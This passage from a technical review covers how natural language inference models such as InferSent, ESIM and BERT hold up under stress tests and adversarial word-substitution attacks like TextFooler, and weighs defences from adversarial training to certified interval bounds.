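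The association between "not" and contradiction can still be harmful. InferSent tended to predict contradiction on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons with "not", where the two sentences shared nearly all their other words. The longer phrase probably adds enough unrelated words to outweigh that association. The word average loses another 9.9 points when the phrase changes from "and true is true" to "and false is not true", so the choice of phrase matters more for some models. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that the test covers only "not" and misses other words that signal contradiction, such as "never" and "anything".

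On the length test, false neutrals rose to only 43.5% of InferSent's errors, and it beat the mean-pooling BiLSTM by 9 points. InferSent's max pooling could explain this. MultiNLI premises average about 22 words, so five copies of "and true is true" supply nearly half of the states in a mean, while copies after the first should add little to a maximum. But the stacked encoder also uses max pooling, and it scored 48.2%.

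### Misspelt words and the pooling question

The spelling test either swaps two neighbouring letters ("teh") or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("contractimg"). Both errors usually produce a word unknown to an encoder that looks up whole words, and InferSent scored almost the same on each (57.8% and 57.7%).

It made little difference which word had the typo. InferSent scored 58.3% when the typo was in a noun or adjective and 57.5% when it was in a function word, such as a pronoun or an article. (The 58.3% in the main table appears to be the noun and adjective result, since the two sets of figures agree for every model.) This is more surprising, because losing "the" should do less harm than losing "dog". Naik and colleagues suggest that many of the nouns are names that had no vector even before the typo. Another possibility is that the harm comes partly from the presence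 of an unknown word, whichever word it replaces. That would make sense if their version of InferSent gave unknown words a placeholder vector, but not if it deleted them, as Facebook's released code does.

Misspellings cost InferSent 12.0 points and the stacked encoder 23.1, while the mean-pooling BiLSTM lost 5.2 and the word average 3.2. Naik and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to mean pooling, which reduces the effect of any single word, and, for the character-aware encoder, to character information.

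The pattern fits the argument that averaging dilutes a typo, but the argument is incomplete. A mean over $T$ words reduces one word's contribution to $1/T$, but it reduces the contribution of every informative word by the same factor. A classifier trained on such vectors can compensate with larger weights, which also enlarge the effect of the typo. The typo's effect depends on how far it moves the vector compared with the differences that separate the labels, and nobody measured that here. The encoders also differ in more than their pooling. InferSent and the stacked encoder both take a maximum, yet one lost nearly twice as much as the other.

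Character information does not reliably solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues gave ESIM, the cross-sentence model, an extra network that processes the letters of each word, then trained it further on up to 1,000 misspelt examples. Most of the gap between its accuracy on the original and misspelt examples remained, as it did for ordinary ESIM, so they conclude that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents words.

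To test the dilution idea, one would train the same BiLSTM twice and change only the pooling. The two versions would need:

- the same size, training data, optimiser, matching features and classifier
- the same word vectors, either fixed in both or trained in both
- the same treatment of unknown words
- a maximum that ignores padding, given the fault in early InferSent code
- several random seeds, since a single run can differ by a point or so by chance

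Two further comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. Deleting the word instead of misspelling it would separate the effect of losing a word from the effect of adding a strange one. Splitting the results by sentence length would directly test whether dilution explains the result. If it does, mean pooling should protect long sentences better than short ones.

### Training on the test phrases

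Naik and colleagues also tried to fix the negation problem with more data. They copied every training pair, added "and false is not true" to each copy, and retrained two encoders on the original and altered pairs. They then tested the encoders on that phrase and on a new tautology, "green is not red".

| Encoder | Original data | "false is not true" | "green is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, before | 70.2 | 51.4 | not tested |
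| BiLSTM, after | 70.2 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Stacked BiLSTM, before | 74.2 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Stacked BiLSTM, after | 66.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

The BiLSTM recovered almost completely on the phrase it had trained on but scored only 49.0% on the new one. It had learned to ignore one particular string of words. Without a score for "green is not red" before retraining, we can't tell whether any of the improvement carried over, but if any did, it clearly wasn't enough. The stacked encoder improved by about 10 points on the old phrase and lost 7.6 points on the original data.

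Liu and colleagues showed that such a repair needs little data. Training ESIM on 100 altered examples closed more than 90% of the performance gap on both the word overlap and negation tests, with hardly any loss on ordinary MultiNLI. They infer that these two tests exploit a gap in the training data and reveal little about what the model can represent. That seems right, but they did not try other phrases, and Naik and colleagues' result suggests that the repair may be just as narrow.

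On the number test, 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM but substantially lowered its original accuracy. The three rules explain both effects because a model can learn them quickly, but they give wrong answers on normal sentences.

### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test from ordinary sentences rather than unnatural ones with added tautologies. They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word, or occasionally a short phrase, to make each hypothesis. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term gives entailment, as when "sad" becomes "unhappy". Replacing it with an antonym or a different member of the same category gives contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar.

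Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data and has a pretrained vector, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure. A filter removed replacements that produced rare combinations of neighbouring words, and three workers checked each remaining pair. The final set has 8,193 pairs, and estimated human accuracy on it is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

| Model, trained on SNLI | How it works | SNLI | New test | New test, MultiNLI added to training |
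|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | encodes sentences separately | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| DAM | compares words across sentences | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| ESIM | compares words across sentences | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | ESIM with WordNet relations | 88.6 | 83.5 | not tested |

The stacked encoder fell by 23.8 points, about as much as ESIM and less than DAM, so comparing words across the sentences did not help by itself. InferSent's 65.6% in Talman and colleagues' later test is in the same range. KIM, which uses information about how each word in one sentence relates to the matching word in the other, such as whether they are antonyms, lost only 5.1 points. A sentence encoder can't use this information in the same way because it encodes each sentence separately.

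Because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, better than KIM or a direct WordNet lookup (85.8%). Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the set for training or as a main test. The models score low largely because they readily label similar sentences as entailment. This tendency also raises their scores on synonyms, where ESIM scored 99.7%.

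Accuracy varied enormously between types of word. ESIM got 96.1% of colours right but 21.0% of ordinals ("fifth" and "16th") and 3.3% of planets. Colours are common in photo captions and planets are not. How often the model had seen the two words together in a contradiction made a large difference:

| Training contradictions with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
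| ESIM accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

A handful of examples is enough for a given word pair, but there are a huge number of possible pairs. The word vectors make the problem harder, since words that exclude each other often occur in the same contexts and get similar vectors. DAM, which keeps its word vectors fixed as InferSent does, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors was 0.5 to 0.6, and 20.2% when it was above 0.9.

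### Swapping a pair of words

A model that has learned that sunrise and sunset exclude each other should give the same answer whichever word is in the premise. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) tests this by taking SNLI training pairs with one antonym in each sentence and swapping the two words. It tests DAM, ESIM and a recurrent model whose encoding of the hypothesis depends on the premise, so none is a sentence encoder.

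The three models had apparently learned each order of a word pair separately. Swapping the words had little effect on overall scores. DAM stayed at 94.6%, and ESIM fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. But most of the swapped pairs also occurred in their new order in the training data. On the 40 examples where they did not, ESIM scored 60% and DAM 50%. The sample is small, but the difference was significant for all three models.

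The models also tended to repeat their earlier answer. Swapping the antonyms never changed the correct label, so a model that ignored the swap would have looked robust. To check for this, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues replaced one antonym with a word close in meaning to the other, so that "a young mother" became "an aged mother" in an example whose premise described an elderly woman. This changed the correct label in about half of the cases. In one such set, ESIM scored 55.4% on the examples whose label changed, and in 100 of its 131 errors it kept its earlier prediction.

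Swapping a general word with a more specific one exposed the problem more clearly. A pair with "footbridge" in the premise and "bridge" in the hypothesis can be entailment, but exchanging the two words makes it neutral. Where the swap changed the correct label, ESIM's accuracy was 31.5%, about chance. Unlike with antonyms, the models did no worse on word pairs whose swapped order was missing from the training data. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues think that pretrained word vectors already encode which of two words is more general.

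All these examples are edited training sentences, so the models may have partly memorised the originals. This would make them more likely to repeat the old answer, so the effect could be weaker on new text.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the stress tests. *ESNLIR* (2025), a Spanish inference dataset, reuses four of the rules for building them, with "y falso no es verdadero" as its negation phrase. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, ran the original English tests on large language models, giving each model eight labelled SNLI examples in the prompt.

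| Model | SNLI | Stress tests | Stress tests, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.5 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B, distilled) | 59.6 | 66.0 | 68.1 |

For the last column, the prompt examples include an argument for each of the three labels, and the model writes such arguments before it answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. All of them score far higher than InferSent did on most of the individual tests, but their scores pool the tests, so antonyms could still be harder than tautologies. The drop from SNLI overstates the effect of the stress, because the tests come mostly from MultiNLI, which is harder than SNLI even unaltered.

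Unknown words remain a problem for some transformers. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) replaced words in SNLI with emoji, which the small transformer ELECTRA converts to a single "unknown" symbol. ELECTRA's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.9%. RoBERTa-large can represent any character by breaking unfamiliar ones into pieces, but its accuracy fell almost as much, from 93.1% to 85.1%. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on the task, lost 4.9 points.

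Aluguvelly also added a slang filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of each hypothesis, much like an added tautology. ELECTRA's accuracy fell to 80.2%, but its errors tended towards contradiction instead of neutral. It labelled 14% of entailed pairs as contradictions, compared with 4% when emoji replaced words. Added words therefore do not always push predictions towards neutral, and a short unfamiliar word can affect them differently from a four-word clause.

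Converting emoji back to words before the model receives them restored ELECTRA to 88.7%, and training it on sentences with fillers restored it to 89.4% on such sentences. However, the training and test fillers came from the same list, so the second fix may work only for those fillers, just as the BiLSTM's fix worked only for "and false is not true".

Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, returned to replacing single words but made the task as easy as they could. They replaced a word that occurs in both sentences, such as "girl", with the same plausible alternative in each, which kept the label and the amount of word overlap the same. Fine-tuned transformers and two language models of 8 and 9 billion parameters were nearly as accurate on individual variants as on the originals. But accuracy dropped significantly when a model had to get most or all variants of the same example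 right. Average accuracy can thus hide predictions that depend on the particular word, even when the reasoning required is the same.

Newer language models can also fail to change their answer when the meaning of the input changes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models completed pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation, and they changed their answer in just 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The task was prompt completion rather than inference, but the failure resembles ESIM giving the same answer after a word swap.

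Good scores on altered text can also be misleading. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from MultiNLI examples, which should make most of them unanswerable. Models that answered directly still kept 36% to 72% of their accuracy above chance, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models. To rule out memorised test data, the paper also used 368 newly written examples. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on those in MultiNLI's style than on those without its telltale wording, but removing function words too eliminated this advantage. The paper therefore recommends publishing a hypothesis-only score next to any robustness result.

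## Searched word substitutions and defences against them

Unlike a stress test, an adversarial attack searches for changes that fool one particular model. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked InferSent this way, along with ESIM and BERT. They count an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ as an adversarial example if

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \ge \epsilon,$$

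where $F$ is the model's prediction, Sim is a similarity score, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest acceptable similarity.

These conditions don't require the correct label to stay the same after a substitution. They test robustness only if similar sentences have the same label, but in natural language inference, changing a single word can change the correct label from entailment to neutral.

### Two ways to search

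TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, needs no access to the model's weights. It sends sentences to the model and receives the probability of each label. To find the words that matter most, it deletes each word $w$ in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label $Y$ drops:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w).$$

If the deletion changes the prediction, the rise in the new label's probability counts too. TextFooler then skips very common words such as "the" and works through the rest, starting with the most influential:

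1. It collects up to 50 likely synonyms, using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence and discards it if a sentence encoder gives the result too low a similarity score.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

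For example, it changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", which was enough to change BERT's answer.

Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 59.2%, compared with 4.0% under the full attack.

TextFooler never reverses a replacement. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack that instead explores combinations of changes with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 altered versions of a sentence and scores each by the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label. To make a new version, it picks two existing ones, favouring high scores, takes each word from one or the other at random, and then replaces one more word. The replacement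 comes from that word's eight nearest synonyms, after a language model has removed those that fit the context badly. The search runs for at most 20 rounds.

Alzantot and colleagues' attack succeeded on 70% of 500 SNLI examples that the target had classified correctly. In one, changing "runner" to "racer" turned entailment into contradiction. Jin and colleagues compare this 70% with their own attack's 95.8% and list InferSent as the target, but Alzantot and colleagues attacked a simpler model that sums word vectors. They also allowed changes to at most a quarter of the words, about two in a typical hypothesis, and counted only switches between entailment and contradiction as successes.

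Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared the genetic search and TextFooler's search more fairly by running both on BERT with the same rules for acceptable replacements. On film reviews, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. TextFooler had appeared more successful because its rules were looser. Its real advantage is that it needed only 77 queries per review, while the genetic search needed more than 3,000.

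### Results from 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked each model on 1,000 test examples. The MultiNLI figures below are for the matched half.

| Model | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after | SNLI words changed | SNLI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.3 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 6.7 | 18.0% | 0.50 |
| ESIM | 86.5 | 5.1 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 18.1% | 0.47 |
| BERT | 89.4 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 18.5% | 0.45 |

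The altered SNLI texts averaged eight words, so changing 18% of a text's words means changing one or two. The attack needed only about 60 queries per example.

These scores are far below those from the stress tests, but the two kinds of test measure different things. Naik and colleagues gave the model one altered version of each example, while TextFooler tries dozens and needs only one to succeed. An accuracy of 3.5% therefore means that TextFooler can find a version InferSent gets wrong for nearly every example, not that InferSent gets nearly every reworded sentence wrong.

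The weakness extends beyond BiLSTMs and beyond models that encode the two sentences separately. ESIM, which compares the sentences word by word, and BERT, a pretrained transformer, both lost over 80 points on SNLI. All three models share training data and may rely on its annotation artifacts, which a synonym can remove, although Jin and colleagues did not test this.

They tested whether an example made to fool one model also fools another. The table gives accuracy on SNLI, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

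| Examples made against | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | – | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| ESIM | 49.4 | – | 59.3 |
| BERT | 58.2 | 54.6 | – |

Unattacked, these models score between 84% and 89%, so they lose roughly 20 to 35 points on examples made for another model. The models therefore share a substantial weakness, but most of the damage in the direct attacks depends on fitting the changes to the target. Jin and colleagues suggest that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but on SNLI those made against ESIM transferred slightly better on average.

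Some of this transfer may not be error. If a substitution changes the correct label, a second model that predicts the new label is still marked wrong.

### Whether the examples are valid

Jin and colleagues describe a substitution that changes the correct label. The premise is about a kid in a red hat running, and the hypothesis is "a kid is running". If the attack changes the hypothesis to "a girl is running", the label should change from entailment to neutral, because the kid might be a boy. A model that switches to neutral is right, but the attack is still counted as a success. Other substitutions produce bad English, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaces "shows".

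To see how common such problems are, Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 SNLI examples made against BERT. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 85% of the time. The judges also rated the altered versions' meaning as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.86. Some disagreement is normal even without an attack, since individual annotators match SNLI's official label only about 89% of the time. Invalid examples therefore probably explain part of the fall in BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, but they can't explain all of it. Nobody ran this check on the examples made against InferSent.

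The automatic similarity scores look much worse, at 0.50 for InferSent and 0.45 for BERT. They come from the same encoder that TextFooler uses as its filter, which seems to measure similarity poorly for short sentences. The filter hardly restricted the attack on SNLI, since removing it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 4.0% to 3.6% and the average similarity only from 0.45 to 0.44.

The filter, the *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), also isn't independent of the models under attack, because its training data includes SNLI. An encoder trained on the same pairs as the target may miss the same differences in meaning and let invalid examples through. It may also be too sensitive to the same substitutions and reject harmless synonyms that would have changed the target's prediction.

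Morris and colleagues looked more closely at whether the changes keep the meaning. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the original meaning had survived, and required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those from the genetic attack 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

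They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the sentence vectors, and it rejects changes that introduce grammatical errors. The table shows how often attacks on BERT succeeded.

| Attack | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| All the stricter checks | 7.2% | 14.8% |
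| Without the sentence check | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the word check | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the grammar check | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym substitution once the changes have to preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is probably too strong for inference models. They chose the two thresholds from ratings of word pairs and altered reviews, and collected no human judgements on SNLI or MultiNLI. Changing one word usually moves the vector of an eight-word hypothesis more than that of a long review, so a cut-off of 0.98 is likely to exclude many valid changes. The new sentence filter is a BERT encoder trained on AllNLI and then on similarity ratings, so it has even more in common with the models under attack than the old filter did. The real success rate for valid substitutions could be well above 7%, though it is certainly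 well below 94%.

### Adding the examples to the training data

The simplest defence is to attack the training examples, add the altered versions that fool the model to the training set with their original labels, and train again. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way and attacked it again. Its accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI and from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews.

Even these gains may be partly due to chance. Morris and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness. They suspect that Jin and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the data. Alzantot and colleagues also found no benefit for an LSTM that classified reviews, although it learned the 1,000 added examples almost perfectly. The BiLSTM that Naik and colleagues retrained on "false is not true" had a similar problem with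 new phrases. Inference data carry a further risk, because an invalid example that keeps its old label teaches the model something false, such as that every running kid is a girl.

Extra data can help more when the set of allowed changes is small and fixed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word at most eight alternatives, chosen in advance, and added four random variants of every training example. This raised the accuracy of a model that sums word vectors from 40.5% to 68.5% on SNLI under a genetic attack. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the best result with the same method was only 35.2%. A few random variants cover a fair share of the possible changes to a short hypothesis, but a typical review has about $10^{31}$ variants.

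### Training with rules of logic

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, avoid the question of whether a substitution keeps its label. They search for sentences on which a model's answers break a rule of logic, so at least one answer must be wrong whatever the sentences mean. Their rules include the following:

- Every sentence entails itself.
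- If one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first.
- If $a$ entails $b$ and $b$ entails $c$, then $a$ entails $c$.

For the rule about contradiction, the size of a violation is

$$J(s_1, s_2) = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\text{con} \mid s_1, s_2) - p(\text{con} \mid s_2, s_1)\bigr).$$

If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 with two sentences in one order and 0.2 in the other, the violation is 0.7. The search starts from real or generated sentences, then changes a word or adds or removes a phrase to increase the violation. A language model filters out unnatural results. Training minimises the usual loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times the violations the search finds.

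Before this training, the models often broke the rules. The cBiLSTM, a recurrent model whose encoding of the hypothesis depends on the premise, failed to predict that a sentence entails itself for 23.8% of the sentences in SNLI's training data. When it labelled a pair a contradiction, it gave the reversed pair a different label 46.2% of the time. DAM did this 16.7% of the time and ESIM 9.8%.

To measure the effect, Minervini and Riedel took the SNLI test pairs on which each model was least consistent, added a copy of each pair with the premise and hypothesis swapped, and labelled the copies by hand.

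| Model | SNLI test, before | SNLI test, after | Its 100 least consistent pairs, before | Its 100 least consistent pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0 | 81.1 | 51.5 | 92.5 |
| DAM | 86.3 | 86.4 | 47.4 | 83.3 |
| ESIM | 87.3 | 87.6 | 52.1 | 78.1 |

The models improved greatly on the inconsistent pairs, and they also improved on pairs chosen to expose one of the other models. For example, DAM rose from 55.7% to 71.4% on the pairs selected with ESIM. But these pairs test the same consistency that the training rewarded, so the gains do not show that the models would resist synonyms. A model can also satisfy the rule about contradiction while labelling both orders of a pair wrongly.

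Minervini and Riedel did not test InferSent, but its features would make some of their logical rules easier to satisfy. When a sentence is paired with itself, $|u-v|$ is zero in every dimension, which is an obvious sign of entailment. If the classifier gave $u$ and $v$ equal weights for contradiction, swapping the sentences would not change the contradiction score. The predicted label could still change, because the entailment and neutral scores might.

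### Bounds that cover every substitution

A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful substitution exists. A hypothesis with six replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has $9^6$, or 531,441, variants, so trying them all is slow even for short sentences. Jia and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on the model's output that hold for every variant at once.

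For each number in a word's vector, interval bound propagation takes the lowest and highest values among the word and its allowed synonyms. It then computes lower and upper limits for the output of each later step of the network. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses an input's upper limit where its weight is positive and its lower limit where its weight is negative. For increasing functions such as $\sigma$ and $\tanh$, applying the function to the input's limits gives the output's limits. For the products in an LSTM's gates, the limits are the smallest and largest results from the four combinations of input limits. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the model's answer is certified for every allowed combination of substitutions.

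Their BiLSTM averaged its hidden states, but the method also works with max pooling. The maximum can never fall when one of its inputs rises, so if the state at word $t$ lies between $\ell_{t,i}$ and $r_{t,i}$ in dimension $i$, the pooled value satisfies

$$\max_t \ell_{t,i} \;\le\; v_i \;\le\; \max_t r_{t,i}.$$

Suppose the hypothesis is "dogs chase cats" and the attacker may replace only "cats", with either "felines" or "kitties". In a toy encoder, dimension 1 comes from the forward LSTM, where the substitution can change only the last state, and dimension 2 comes from the backward LSTM, where it can change all three states.

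| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| "chase" | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| "cats" or a synonym | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| **Maximum** | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| **Mean** | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.33 |

No replacement can change the maximum in dimension 1, because "dogs" always has the largest value there. The range in dimension 2 is also narrower for the maximum than for the mean, but that isn't always the case. The range of a maximum can be as wide as the widest range among the words, though never wider. The range of a mean is the average of the words' ranges, which can be smaller than the range of the maximum.

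The classifier comes next. Suppose the premise vector has $u_2 = 0.2$, neutral is the only serious rival to the correct label, entailment, and entailment leads by

$$m = 0.2 + v_2 - 2\,|u_2 - v_2|.$$

With $v_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the difference $|u_2 - v_2|$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The method therefore calculates a worst case of $0.2 + 0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.1$ and can't certify the answer. The answer is still safe, because $m$ equals $0.6 - v_2$ for every $v_2$ in this range, which is at least 0.1. The calculated worst case is too low because it uses $v_2 = 0.3$ in one place and $v_2 = 0.5$ in another, and no sentence has both values. InferSent's matching features use each number in $v$ three times, so they would make the worst-case estimate loose in the same way in every dimension.

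Jia and colleagues reduce the slack by training the model to minimize a weighted sum of the normal loss and an upper limit on that loss over all variants. In the table, "under attack" is accuracy against a genetic search, and "certified" is the share of examples that the model provably gets right for every allowed variant. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. For SNLI, the attacker could change only the hypothesis.

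| Model and data | Training | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sum, SNLI | normal | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| | random variants added | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| | worst-case limits | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| DAM, SNLI | normal | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| | random variants added | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| | worst-case limits | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| BiLSTM with mean pooling, IMDB | normal | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| | random variants added | 33.0 | 0.0 |
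| | worst-case limits | 64.7 | 63.0 |

On SNLI, this training gives only 3 to 7 points more accuracy under attack than training on random variants. Its larger benefit is the guarantee. It lowered the word-sum model's ordinary accuracy from 83% to 79%.

The BiLSTM had the weakest guarantee of the models tested on IMDB, probably because the slack grows at each recurrent step. SNLI's short hypotheses should make this less of a problem for InferSent, but its fixed GloVe vectors would be a bigger obstacle. Jia and colleagues trained an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter limits. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews with a convolutional network, and guessing gets about half of them right.

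The seemingly simpler defence of giving all synonyms the same vector would also merge words with very different meanings, because synonymy spreads through chains of neighbours. Jia and colleagues found that it would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group that includes both "good" and "terrible".

A certificate's value also depends on the accuracy of its synonym list. If the list for "kid" includes "girl", the certificate guarantees that the model's prediction will stay the same even when that substitution changes the correct label. The certificate also does not cover other kinds of rewording. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of the field, cites experiments in which models trained with interval bounds still lacked robustness to changes in syntax and meaning.

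### Later defences, up to 2026

Interval bounds need a formula for every operation in the network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by classifying many randomly altered copies of a text and certifying the result from the statistics of the answers. This works for any model, including BERT, but the paper tests it on reviews, not on inference. Guarantees for ordinary models remain rare. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) checked BERT on 200 sampled test examples and found that only 6.42% of its SNLI predictions withstood every possible four-word substitution. This is a severe test, because four words is close to half of a typical SNLI hypothesis.

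Two other defences train on the whole region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) tested the first on SNLI with a word-sum model, DAM and BERT. This defence was generally more accurate under attack than competing methods and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) introduced the second, ASCC, and tested it on SNLI with a word-sum model and DAM. It tested a BiLSTM only on IMDB.

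Research on recurrent networks has continued. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how strongly each output can respond to each input. If $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ everywhere, then changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by at most

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

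Training adds the sum of all the $M_{ij}$ to the loss. The table gives results for a BiLSTM on IMDB.

| Training | No attack | Genetic attack | Particle swarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 77.6 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| ASCC | 84.3 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Limits on slopes | 89.6 | 77.8 | 84.3 |

The new method keeps ordinary accuracy and is more than 11 times as fast to train as interval bounds. However, Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", but they also report the same number as accuracy against the particle swarm attack. Accuracy against one search doesn't certify robustness, and the genetic attack lowered the same model's accuracy to 77.8%.

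Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change. Their new bound adds a term that is never negative to the old bound. The old bound was already valid, and the new one is never tighter for a given model, so any benefit must come from how the penalty affects training. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a question-topic dataset, and a lead of 23.4 points over the earlier method. This implies a baseline of 67.3%, which matches the earlier method's accuracy against one attack, for a convolutional network that scored only 72.8% on unaltered text. A model can't be more accurate under attack than without one, so the two results are hard to compare unless the new model is also far more accurate on unaltered text.

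None of these defences has a published test on InferSent, and the recurrent networks that faced synonym attacks mostly classified single texts:

| Defence | Inference models tested | Recurrent networks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adding attacked examples | BERT | LSTM on IMDB |
| Rules of logic | cBiLSTM, DAM, ESIM | cBiLSTM on SNLI and MultiNLI |
| Interval bounds | word sum, DAM | BiLSTM on IMDB |
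| ASCC | word sum, DAM | BiLSTM on IMDB |
| Limits on slopes | none | BiLSTM on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers |

Word substitutions can still cause errors in large language models. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) replaced words in XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, and found Gemini 1.5 Flash vulnerable in every language tested. BERT proposed replacements that fit the context but did not necessarily keep the meaning. For example, "cat" fits most sentences about a dog, so some of the lost accuracy may come from substitutions that changed the correct label.

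## Transformer encoders trained on the same sentence pairs

Within two years of InferSent, researchers had replaced the BiLSTM with a transformer trained on the same sentence pairs. A transformer processes all the words of a sentence at once. In each layer, attention mixes information from the other words into each word's vector.

The bigger change was pretraining. InferSent started with GloVe vectors and random recurrent weights, so it had to learn from the inference pairs how words combine. BERT, which Google released in 2018, had already learned to fill in missing words in a very large body of text, so training on the inference pairs only had to adjust it.

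### The Universal Sentence Encoder

Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), also from 2018, came between the two. *Universal Sentence Encoder* describes two versions, each producing 512 numbers per sentence, an eighth as many as InferSent. One is a transformer that adds up its output vectors for the words and divides by the square root of the sentence length. The other averages the vectors of words and of adjacent word pairs, then passes the result through a small network. The averaging version is faster on long sentences because its running time grows in proportion to sentence length, while the transformer's grows with the square of the length.

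Both versions of USE learned from several tasks at once. Two tasks, predicting neighbouring sentences (as SkipThought does) and matching a remark with its reply, used unlabelled text from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and forums. SNLI supplied the labelled data. The paper states that SNLI improved transfer but gives no figure, so it is unclear how much of USE's success came from the inference pairs.

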